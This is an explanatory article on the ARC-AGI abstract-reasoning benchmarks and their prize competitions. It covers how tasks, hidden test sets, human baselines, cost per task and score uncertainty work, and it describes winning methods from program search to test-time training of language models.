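# How benchmark competitions measure progress in AI abstraction and reasoning

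## The puzzles, the hidden test sets and how scores and costs are counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A benchmark competition adds a deadline, a public ranking and usually prize money, so many teams work on the same problems under the same rules. Past examples include the ImageNet challenge in image recognition and the DARPA Grand Challenge in autonomous driving.

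The main series of contests in abstract reasoning uses the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, and its scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with a person.

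The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and offered $20,000. Two ARCathon contests followed in 2022 and 2023 with $100,000 each, and ARC Prize 2024 raised the prize money to $1.1 million (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). By 2026 it was $2 million. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has run the contest since 2024. Both the foundation and the contest are usually called "ARC Prize". The foundation also tests the models that AI companies sell and plots their results on the same charts as the contest results, although the test conditions are very different.

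### A puzzle worked by hand

An ARC puzzle, or task, consists of coloured grids. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that some unstated rule makes of it, and then a test input whose output is missing. The job is to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. The data files store colours as digits from 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy example small enough to solve on paper (a slash separates the top row from the bottom row):

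| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Every input has one coloured cell in an otherwise empty grid, and every output has that colour everywhere. So the rule seems to be to fill the grid with that colour, which gives 8 8 / 8 8, the official answer.

But in all three demonstrations the coloured cell is in the left column, so a solver could just as well infer the rule "fill the grid with whatever colour the left column contains". That rule reproduces all three outputs, but on the test input, where the left column is empty, it yields a grid of zeros. People pass it over because it is needlessly complicated. A program that looks for any rule consistent with the examples must be given that preference for simpler rules or learn it.

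The rules allow two attempts per test grid, so a solver that finds two plausible answers can submit both. ARC Prize (2025), in the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, gives this ambiguity as the main reason for the second attempt, which also allows for mistakes in the puzzles. Chollet's original rules were looser, allowing three attempts with feedback after each on whether it was right. In the Kaggle contest, an entry now submits exactly two grids for each test input and scores if either matches, so it cannot use feedback on the first guess to choose the second.

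The output must match the correct grid exactly. The solver chooses its height and width as well as every cell, and an answer with one wrong cell out of several hundred scores the same as no answer. Real tasks are much larger than the toy example, with grids of up to 30 by 30. In the original collection, the median input was about 9 by 10, and tasks had 3.3 demonstrations on average.

The rules are also harder. A typical ARC-AGI-1 task has one transformation, such as "objects fall down", while Chollet and Knoop's team built ARC-AGI-2 tasks out of several rules that interact. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver must stack shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outline. In a third, rectangles with different numbers of holes show which colour to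 give to the shapes with the same number of holes.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The format follows from a criticism of how AI researchers had measured progress for decades, by performance at games such as chess, Go and video games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at any one task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

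His formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces from experience. The skill program is then frozen and faces new situations, and its average score there is the skill. A chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence that went into it belongs largely to its programmers. On an ARC task, the intelligent system is whatever studies the demonstrations, and the skill program is the rule it comes up with. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models that solve a task can reuse its rule, also treats the demonstrations as the experience and the rule as the skill.

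Chollet's formula divides the difficulty of the generalisation by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages this ratio over the tasks in an agreed scope, weighting each task by its value. The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so no ARC contest has reported the formula's value. An ARC score is instead the share of tasks solved. The contests try to hold the rest of the formula steady by using new tasks, giving few examples for each, and permitting only a short list of prior knowledge.

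That list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that Elizabeth Spelke did much to establish. According to the theory, people are born with four basic systems of knowledge. They expect objects to hold together, persist and act on each other by contact, and they expect some objects to be agents with goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and a sense of space, which includes distance, orientation, and inside versus outside. Chollet's puzzles assume only this knowledge. Numbers stay below about ten, and there are no words, arrows, cats or dogs, since a solver would need to have learned what those are.

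Chollet offered his definition of intelligence as a usable one, not the only true one. The respondent in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet also conceded that nobody had shown that a high ARC score predicts anything outside ARC, and that the list of innate knowledge was still an open scientific problem. He acknowledged that a thousand tasks might overlap enough for some unintelligent shortcut to work. He wanted public contests partly because he thought competitors after prize money would quickly find any such shortcut.

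### Public, semi-private and private tasks

All of this depends on the tasks being new to both the system and its developer, who could otherwise solve them and write the answers into the program. That is why the test sets are hidden.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
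| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests |
| Private | 100 | 120 | A few trusted people |

The ARC-AGI-1 figures and the sizes of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 sets come from Chollet and colleagues. The public ARC-AGI-2 figures come from ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public download page for the tasks. Other summaries give different figures. Chollet's 2019 paper lists 200 private tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, lists only the 400 training tasks that carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

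Teams train and experiment on the public set. The private set determines the final ranking, and only contest entries are run on it, on machines without an internet connection. Even so, a hidden set becomes a less reliable test as it is reused. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and over those years the organisers gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little, but a team that keeps a change because it raised the score by a point has learned something about a hidden task. Thousands of such changes can tune a program to those 100 tasks without anyone seeing them. Since 2025, the live standings have therefore shown semi-private scores, and the organisers compute private scores once, after the deadline.

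The semi-private set dates from mid-2024. It exists because commercial models run on their makers' servers, so the puzzles must be sent there to test them. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that limited leakage is possible over time, which is why the set is called "semi-private". ARC Prize also replaces the benchmark roughly once a year.

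ARC Prize also checks for overfitting by comparing a system's scores across the evaluation sets, which works only if the sets are equally hard. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks turned out easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers sorted tasks so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, so a system that does much better on the public tasks has probably learned those tasks. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's system on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. The check cannot detect a model that has practised on imitations of the whole format, since such practice would raise all three scores together.

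### What "easy for humans" rests on

ARC Prize describes its puzzles as easy for humans and hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-1, the claim about humans was based on very few people. Two testers tried the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran a formal study between November 2024 and May 2025, testing 407 people from a range of professions in a conference room in San Diego. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and held up to 34 people. Each participant was paid $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for every task solved. Participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. Of these, 62% succeeded, and the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes. None of the background factors the researchers recorded, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical training, had a clear relationship with performance.

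The study's headline claim is that people solved 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. This means that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. The 100% is partly a product of selection, because only tasks that met this condition were kept. Individuals did much worse, solving 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final sets. ARC Prize's launch table, based on the data it had in March 2025, lists 100% for a panel of at least two people and 60% for the average person.

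The lower figure may slightly understate human ability. Any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a hard one and moved on to earn the next $5 was counted as having failed. Anyone who compares an AI score with "human level" has to choose between these figures. A system at 70%, for example, beats the average participant but falls well short of the panel.

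Tasks that are "easy" for people also take longer in ARC-AGI-2 than in ARC-AGI-1. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks require hardly any thought. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third benchmark, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds (5 minutes) to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. The earlier San Diego figure for ARC-AGI-2 was 2.7 minutes, which is lower but still well above the ARC-AGI-1 average.

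### Two routes to a score

An open entry is a program that a team submits to the Kaggle contest. It runs offline, which keeps the puzzles from leaking and prevents the program from calling a company's model. In 2025 an entry had four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, which are fairly modest data-centre chips, and twelve hours to attempt the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets, or three minutes a task. To be eligible for money, a team must release its own code under a licence that effectively places it in the public domain, and any code it borrows must at least be open source. Since 2025 teams have had to publish before they learn their private score, so they can't wait for the result and then decide to keep a good method secret. In the 2025 contest the grand prize of $700,000 required 85% on the private set, or 102 of the 120 tasks. For 2026 the organisers kept the 85% mark but tied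 it to a $150,000 bonus prize, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page. The "grand prize" on that track is now a $275,000 award for the best write-up of a solution, which judges score on six criteria.

ARC Prize tests commercial models itself through their APIs, the paid interfaces that let one company's software call another's. For ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the model receives the task and returns a grid. By default it cannot run code, and it never has web search, which could leak the hidden puzzles onto the internet. The testers often run a model at several levels of reasoning effort. A run on the semi-private set may cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize scores a single run rather than an average of several, and it marks any unfinished task as wrong.

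To have its models verified by ARC Prize, a company must earn more than $10 million a month from a commercial API. ARC Prize reasons that a model with that many paying customers must be good at more than one benchmark. Outside developers who build software on top of a commercial model can also apply if they publish the full code and stay within the $10,000 limit. ARC Prize accepts few of these applications and reimburses up to $2,500 of the bill.

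The foundation takes donations from AI labs, including some whose models it tests. It discloses these donations, gives donors no access to hidden tasks, and has three academics review its methods: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. The academics do not review individual results.

Open entries and commercial scores support different conclusions. Anyone can read an open entry's code, rerun it on the public tasks, and remove a component to see how the score changes. A commercial score shows what share of the puzzles a product solved and at what price. The company usually does not say how it built the product, so a rise from one year's model to the next could come from a better algorithm, more computing power, more puzzle-like training data, or any mixture of these.

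### What cost per task counts

Since ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has reported a cost next to every score, because a program with unlimited computing power could in principle solve the puzzles by trying every possibility. Cost per task is the total cost of the test run divided by the number of tasks.

The cost of an open entry is an estimate of the value of Kaggle's free hardware, about $50 per submission in 2025. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* divides that by 120 tasks, giving about $0.42 per task. But a submission processes 240 tasks in its twelve hours, which would make it about $0.21. The foundation's contest report gives $0.20 for the top entry of 2025, so it seems to have divided by 240. This factor of two matters when comparing the costs of two open entries, but much less when comparing them with commercial systems, where the $10,000 cap permits up to $83 per task, some 200 times the $0.42.

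For commercial systems, ARC Prize multiplies the number of tokens (word fragments) a model reads and writes by the company's list price. A model that produces 100,000 tokens per puzzle at $10 per million costs $1 a task. If the company halves its price, the same model with the same answers costs $0.50, and its point on the chart moves as though it had become more efficient. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a price includes a profit or a loss. Some unreleased models have no list price, so ARC Prize has had to estimate their cost from the price of a related model.

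Neither figure includes the cost of making the system. Kaggle's limits apply only while the submission is running, so a team may submit a model that took months of computation to train. The verification rules explicitly allow unlimited spending and computing power for training beforehand. This fits poorly with Chollet's 2019 paper, which aimed to prevent developers from achieving high performance through unlimited training data. Efficiency in that paper depended on how much experience a system needs, whereas the cost axis measures dollars spent during the test. Dollars are easier to observe, but a system can become cheaper to run while needing more experience.

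ARC Prize estimates that a person costs $17 a task, based on the attendance fees and bonuses paid in San Diego. That figure includes the effort of recruiting people, only 70% of whom turned up. ARC Prize believes the true limit is closer to $2 to $5. Both figures exclude the person's upbringing and schooling, just as the AI figures exclude training.

Kaggle doubled the available computing power between the 2024 and 2025 contests, which may explain part of an open 2025 entry's advantage over one from 2024.

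### How much 120 tasks can resolve

A test of 120 puzzles is a small sample. If a system would solve a fraction *p* of all puzzles of this kind and is tested on *n* of them, its score will typically fall within one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), of *p*. For a true rate of 24% and 120 puzzles, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 120), or about 3.9 percentage points. Such a system would often score 20% or 28% on a new set of equal difficulty, and occasionally 17% or 31%. The standard error is largest at a true rate of 50%, about 4.6 points, and falls to 3.3 points at 85%.

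The formula treats each task as solved or not solved, but contest scoring gives partial credit on tasks that have two or three test grids. The winning score of 2025, 24.03%, corresponds to 28 and five-sixths tasks out of 120. Fourth and fifth place that year, which each won $5,000, scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of one-sixth of a task. Chollet and colleagues generally disregard ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5%, or fewer than six tasks, as the result of chance pattern matches.

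Because contestants face the same puzzles, whether a larger gap could be luck depends on which tasks each entry solved. Suppose one entry solves 29 tasks and another solves 20. If the stronger entry solved every task the weaker one did, it won all nine tasks on which they differ, which would happen by luck about as often as nine coin tosses all come up heads, or once in 512. If they share only ten solved tasks, the stronger entry alone solved 19 and the weaker alone solved 10, and chance produces a split at least that lopsided about one time in fifteen. The scores are the same in both cases, and only task-by-task results, which contest rankings do not show, can distinguish them.

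The same arithmetic applies to the 85% threshold. A system with a true rate of 80% would clear it by luck roughly one time in ten, and one with a true rate of exactly 85% would clear it only slightly more than half the time. Teams can submit many times during a contest and keep the version that scored best on the live standings, which favours lucky versions, but the single private run at the end removes most of that advantage. Commercial scores have another source of noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same puzzle on different days, and ARC Prize reports one run.

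## The 2020 contest: solving puzzles by program search

The first public contest on Chollet's puzzles ran on Kaggle in the spring of 2020, when 913 teams competed for $20,000. Johan Sokrates Wind, who entered under the name "icecuber", won by solving about 20% of the 100 private tasks with a program that used no machine learning. Neural networks dominated AI research by then, but no entry that relied on them scored above 1%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), an account by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues of the contest held four years later, reports this result. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, solved none of the public evaluation tasks.

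Neural networks of that period usually needed thousands of examples to learn something, and an ARC task supplies about three. A 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can take 10^900 forms, only one of which is correct. Program search instead looks for a short program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. Short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of all grids, and a computer can check each program against the demonstrations by running it.

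### The winning program

Wind first solved 200 ARC tasks by hand, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), which compares the program with a rival solver. That work led to a domain-specific language, a purpose-built set of 142 operations that each take one grid and return another, for instance by mirroring it or cropping it to an object.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how the program handles a new task. It applies the operations to the task's input grids, then to the resulting grids, and so on up to a set depth. It stores every resulting grid, or "piece", in a graph that records which operation made it from which earlier piece. If some chain of operations turns every demonstration input into the correct output, the program runs the same chain on the test input to produce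 a candidate answer.

If no chain fits exactly, a final stage stacks pieces on top of one another, at each step adding the piece that brings the result closest to the demonstration outputs. This helps when, for example, the output shows a shape together with its mirror image, because neither piece alone matches the output. Wind wrote the search in C++ for speed, and the contest entry combined runs at several depths, according to *A Divide-Align-Conquer Strategy for Program Synthesis* (2023).

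### A small search worked through

A library of four operations is enough to show the method and its main weakness. "Mirror" swaps left and right, "flip" swaps top and bottom, "turn" rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise, and "drop" lets every coloured cell fall to the bottom row. The task has two demonstrations (a slash again separates the rows):

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 1 |
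| Pair 2 | 0 2 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 2 0 |
| Test | 0 0 / 3 0 | ? |

None of the four operations reproduces the first output on its own. There are 4 × 4 = 16 chains of two operations, and eight of them turn the first input into the first output. "Mirror, then turn" is one of the eight, but it sends the 2 in the second pair back to the corner where it started, so the search discards it. Five chains reproduce both outputs:

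| Chain | Answer on the test input |
|---|---|
| Mirror, then flip | 0 3 / 0 0 |
| Flip, then mirror | 0 3 / 0 0 |
| Turn, then turn | 0 3 / 0 0 |
| Mirror, then drop | 0 0 / 0 3 |
| Drop, then mirror | 0 0 / 0 3 |

The first three chains all amount to a half turn, which sends the coloured cell to the opposite corner, and most people would probably choose that answer. The two chains with "drop" fit the demonstrations only because the coloured cell starts in the top row in both. One more demonstration with the cell in the bottom row would have eliminated them. The 2020 rules allowed three answers per test grid, so a program could submit both candidates here and score. On a harder task with a larger library, the chains that fit may give many more than three answers, so the program needs a way to rank them, and a common choice is to prefer the shortest chain.

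The number of chains is the size of the library raised to the power of the depth:

| Operations in the chain | Chains, library of 4 | Chains, library of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 142 |
| 2 | 16 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,863,288 |
| 4 | 256 | 406,586,896 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 58 billion |

At a million chains a second, searching the larger library would take three seconds at depth 3, seven minutes at depth 4 and 16 hours at depth 5. Many chains produce the same grids, so a program can slow this growth, though not stop it, by storing the grids and merging duplicates. In the small example, the 16 two-step chains give only nine different sets of results on the three inputs, so the program has nine cases to extend at the next step instead of 16.

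A 2022 paper introduced ARGA, a solver that treats a grid as a set of related objects instead of a field of cells, and reran Wind's program on public training tasks for comparison. Wind's program created about 2.2 million distinct search states, on average, before it reached a correct solution, and took about a minute. ARGA needed only four or five thousand states, though its slower Python code took about as long.

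The same experiment shows how often a chain fits by accident. On 67 tasks that involve adding something to objects, Wind's program reproduced the demonstrations in 35 but gave the right test answer in only 21 of those 35. ARGA matched the demonstrations on 20 tasks and got 17 of them right. With its larger library, Wind's program solved more tasks but also produced many more false solutions, because each added operation brings more rules within reach and creates more ways to match three examples by coincidence.

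Wind, the winner, said, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (quoted in Ferré, 2021, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*). Chollet's definition of intelligence leads to the same conclusion, because Wind worked out which operations mattered by studying 200 tasks, while the program itself learned nothing from one task to the next.

### Slow progress, and what the old entries had solved between them

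Chollet ran ARCathons in 2022 and 2023 with Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, Switzerland. The record on the 100 private tasks rose from 20.6% to 28.5%, then to 31.4%, and was about 33% at the end of 2023, a gain of about a dozen tasks in three years. Chollet and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better libraries, notably one by Michael Hodel. A search program by James Ainooson, a doctoral student, tied for fourth place in 2022, according to Vanderbilt University. By 2023 the record-holding team, MindsAI, had also begun to adjust a language model's weights on each new task.

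Other researchers tried to make the search less dependent on a hand-built list. Ferré's solver looked for the shortest description of a task's grids in terms of coloured shapes and their positions. In a year it went from solving 5 of the 400 public training tasks to solving 29, but it solved only 6 of the 400 harder evaluation tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system that trains a neural network to pick which programs to try first and adds useful combinations of operations to its library. Their version solved three times as many tasks as an earlier DreamCoder attempt. They also found that large language models solved different tasks from the search programs, so an ensemble solved more than any individual system.

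Chollet and colleagues took the slow rise in scores as evidence that AI had stopped becoming more general, even as language models grew. The scores fit that view, but they may also have risen slowly because few people were working on the puzzles. After ARC Prize raised the prize money in 2024, the record rose 22 points in five months.

The organisers also found that 49 of the 100 private tasks had been solved by at least one team in 2020, although no single entry had solved more than about 20. All of those teams had used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carried little information about progress towards general intelligence, since a program could solve it by trying enough combinations.

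They also describe 49% as a score that a simple strategy using fairly little compute could have reached in 2020 by pooling all the entries. The count doesn't fully support this, because hundreds of programs with up to three answers each could have produced hundreds of different answers to one test grid, and the rules allowed only three. A pooled entry would have needed a reliable way to choose among them, so 49% is better read as an upper limit. A single brute-force entry by Agnis Liukis later came fairly close, scoring 40% on the same private tasks.

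The finding was one of the reasons for building ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks combine several rules. As the table of chains shows, combining rules gives a search program far more chains to check. If one rule takes three operations, a library of 142 has about 2.9 million possible chains. A task that combines two such rules needs six operations, which raises the number to about 8 trillion. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) compared 82 approaches to the ARC benchmarks and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for program search, neural networks and hybrids of the two.

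### AlexNot: program search in 2026

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presented AlexNot, a search program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles they found brute force could solve, so AlexNot's result suggests that a better-guided search can solve tasks that plain enumeration cannot.

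AlexNot differs from Wind's program in how it judges candidates and in how it finds them. It judges a program by how well it compresses the demonstrations, measured roughly as the length of the program plus the length of the corrections its output needs. A short rule that gets everything right therefore scores better than a very long program that avoids mistakes by listing every output cell, or a very short one that always returns an empty grid and needs many corrections. Ferré's solver used the same principle.

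Compression makes the preference for simple rules explicit, but the result still depends on the library. In the small search above, all five surviving chains tie at two steps. If the library had "half turn" as a single operation, that rule would be shorter than "drop, then mirror" and would be chosen.

AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs, changes and recombines them, and favours those with better scores. This focuses the search on programs that already explain part of the task, whereas enumeration gives equal time to hopeless and promising beginnings. Pattern-matchers for core-knowledge ideas also help guide it. The search ends with a range of programs and their estimated probabilities, which AlexNot can use to choose the two attempts that the current rules allow. Case and Danger also adapted the method beyond grids, to recover known differential equations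 from sparse, noisy measurements.

The run took 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger price this at $0.000035, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the top entries of 2025. Their price is equivalent to less than half a cent per hour on one processor core, and large cloud companies typically list rates several times higher. Even at ten times the price, AlexNot would cost over 500 times less than NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest at $0.20 per task.

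Case and Danger call AlexNot's score comparable to the top three private scores of 2025. It is in that range, although the second-placed entry scored 16.53% and NVARC 24.03%. Those scores come from hidden tasks, whereas AlexNot's comes from 120 public ones, which gives it a standard error of about three points.

AlexNot runs on all 240 hidden tasks in less than five minutes on Kaggle's machines, which leaves nearly all of the twelve hours for a slower system. Case and Danger used that time to run NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, or nearly 38 of 120 tasks.

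If the two parts had solved entirely different tasks, their scores would add up to about 37%, and if NVARC had already solved everything AlexNot could, the total would have stayed at 24%. The combined score of 31.53% suggests that about nine of the 16 tasks AlexNot solved were new and NVARC had also solved the other seven. This estimate is rough because the three scores come from three different sets of tasks, and NVARC alone could have scored a few points higher or lower on the leaderboard's tasks than on the private ones.

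The overlap is partial because the two methods fail for different reasons. Once AlexNot has the right program, it applies the rule exactly to every cell, but it cannot find a rule that its operations cannot express. A neural network is not limited to a fixed set of operations, but it can get the idea right and still get a cell wrong. With two attempts per test grid, a combined entry can submit one answer from each system, giving up only their second guesses, which are usually weaker. Combining the methods had already helped on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 contest. Chollet and colleagues reported that the best entries using only program search or only direct prediction of the grid scored about 40%, while the top entries combined the two and scored over 50%.

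## The 2024 contest and OpenAI's o3

Language models overtook hand-built program search on Chollet's puzzles in 2024. That year's Kaggle contest ran from June to November, and its 1,430 teams raised the record on the 100 private tasks from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Nobody reached the 85% needed to win the $600,000 grand prize. Less than six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI presented o3, a commercial model that scored 87.5% on the benchmark's 100 semi-private tasks. OpenAI has said little about how o3 worked, and the 87.5% run used far more computing power than the contest allowed.

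### Training on the puzzle itself

The winning open entry scored 53.5%. It came from the ARChitects, a team of two researchers at the University of Mainz and one at Lambda, a cloud-computing company. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes their method.

The entry consists of an open language model from Nvidia with eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and software that feeds it puzzles and picks among its answers. Normally, a language model's weights stay fixed while it receives a puzzle's demonstrations and test input as a string of digits and tries to continue the string with the missing grid. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 5% of the semi-private tasks this way. With test-time training, the software first adjusts the weights on the demonstrations of the puzzle the model is about to solve, which gives it brief practice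 on that puzzle's rule.

Three demonstrations make a tiny training set, so the ARChitects enlarged it by transforming the puzzles. Rotating and mirroring a grid gives eight orientations. If objects fall down in the original puzzle, they fall to the left after a quarter turn clockwise, and the turned puzzle is just as solvable because the demonstrations and the answer turn together. Swapping colours consistently or reordering the demonstrations also leaves the puzzle intact. With the background colour fixed, a task with three demonstrations and three other colours has up to 8 orientations × 6 orders × 504 colour assignments = 24,192 versions.

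The extra versions also help with ambiguity. In the toy puzzle from the first section, a rule about the left column fitted the demonstrations as well as the simple rule did. Rotating or mirroring the puzzle turns the left-column rule into one about the right column, the top row or the bottom row, but the simple rule stays the same in all eight orientations, which makes it easier to learn.

In each practice step, the model receives one version of the puzzle and predicts each output grid in turn from the matching input and the earlier pairs. The software counts errors only from the second output onwards, because the model has no example to work from when it predicts the first. The 64 steps take 51 seconds on average on an RTX 4090 gaming graphics card.

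The model can learn this fast only because the team had already trained it on similar puzzles for 98 hours on a data-centre chip. The puzzles came from RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's set of programs that generate new examples for the 400 public training tasks. The team also cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, with one token per cell. Ordinary vocabularies merge neighbouring digits into one token, which makes columns hard for a model to track.

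### Choosing the answer that survives rotation

After the practice session, the model writes an answer cell by cell, giving a probability to each colour that could come next. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of the colours chosen. The ARChitects used a depth-first search to find every grid with a probability above 9%. The search follows one grid until its running product drops below 9%, then goes back to the last point where another colour was still likely enough and tries that. Since the probabilities of all grids add up to one, at most eleven can exceed 9% in any one version of the puzzle.

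The search runs on 16 versions of each task and turns the resulting grids back to the original orientation. On the public evaluation set, this left an average of 9.3 different candidates per task, from which the software had to pick two. The correct grid was among the candidates for 76% of tasks.

For this it uses the same model as a judge. It turns and recolours each candidate in 16 new ways, has the model compute how likely the candidate is in each version, and multiplies the results. A small invented example shows what multiplying does:

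| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.027 |

Averaging would choose A, but multiplying favors B by a factor of nine because a near-zero probability in one version is enough to give A a low score. Multiplying suits language models because they write the grid from the top left and can't go back, so they may fill in an early cell before working out the part of the puzzle that determines it. When the puzzle is rotated, the model starts from a different corner of the original, where the same mistake may be obvious. Multiplying solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks, compared with 66.6% for averaging and 63.5% for choosing by the single highest probability.

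Franzen and colleagues also measured what each part added, with the eight-billion-weight model and a smaller one from Meta:

| Parts in use | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, two guesses | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one guess in each of 16 versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + choice by multiplied probabilities | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

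Test-time training more than doubled the larger model's score, adding about 27 points, and how the team handled candidate grids afterwards added just as much. By the end, choosing the correct grid from the candidates had become harder than generating it. When the team lowered the threshold for candidates from 9% to 0.5%, the correct grid was among them for 83.5% of tasks, but the final score rose by only 0.2 points and the run took more than six times as long.

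These percentages come from the public evaluation set, while the contest score of 53.5% comes from the private one. The public tasks are easier, which explains part of the 18-point gap. The contest entry and the version in the paper also used different training data, so the gap is not due to any single cause.

The public run cost about two cents a task, at 36 cents an hour for the graphics card. That figure excludes the 98 hours of preparation and the experiments behind the design, for which Lambda lent the team a server with eight data-centre chips.

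The method works somewhat beyond ARC. After training on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, the smaller model solved 53% of new ones with the same search and selection steps. It did not use test-time training because the rules of Sudoku never change. Leading language models solved under 3% on comparable Sudoku tests. The selection step depends on being able to rotate and relabel a grid without changing the problem, which is also possible in Sudoku.

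### The team that kept its code

MindsAI, the record holder from 2023, scored 55.5% in 2024, slightly more than the ARChitects, but received no prize because it declined to publish its code. Jack Cole of MindsAI had proposed test-time training for ARC before the ARChitects used it, as Franzen and colleagues acknowledge. Cole and Mohamed Osman described their approach in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which defends neural networks as a way to solve ARC.

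MindsAI led by two tasks out of 100, so its secrecy held back the field's results only slightly. But nobody else could run the best system and remove its parts one at a time, as the ARChitects did with theirs. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to the benchmark, and conceded that its prizes did not quite suit such companies.

### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

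The ARChitects' model generates the missing grid without producing an explicit rule, an approach called transduction. The alternative is induction, in which the system first finds an explicit rule, usually a program, and then applies it. Wind's 2020 program used induction.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training two copies of a language model with eight billion weights on the same puzzles. One copy was trained for induction, writing a Python program that solves a puzzle, and the other for transduction, predicting the output grid.

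The training puzzles were synthetic. The team wrote 100 "seed" programs by hand, later 160, each with an English description, the rule in Python, and a function that generates suitable input grids. Language models then mixed and altered the seeds to make as many as 400,000 new puzzles. Running the code produced the output grids, so each one followed from its input by a definite rule.

In the first experiments the two copies had similar scores, but each failed most of the tasks that the other solved. To check whether this was due to chance differences between networks, the team retrained both kinds many times from different random starting weights. The models that wrote programs kept solving the same tasks as one another, and so did the models that predicted grids directly. Writing programs worked better for counting and for rules with several steps, while direct prediction worked better for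 perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

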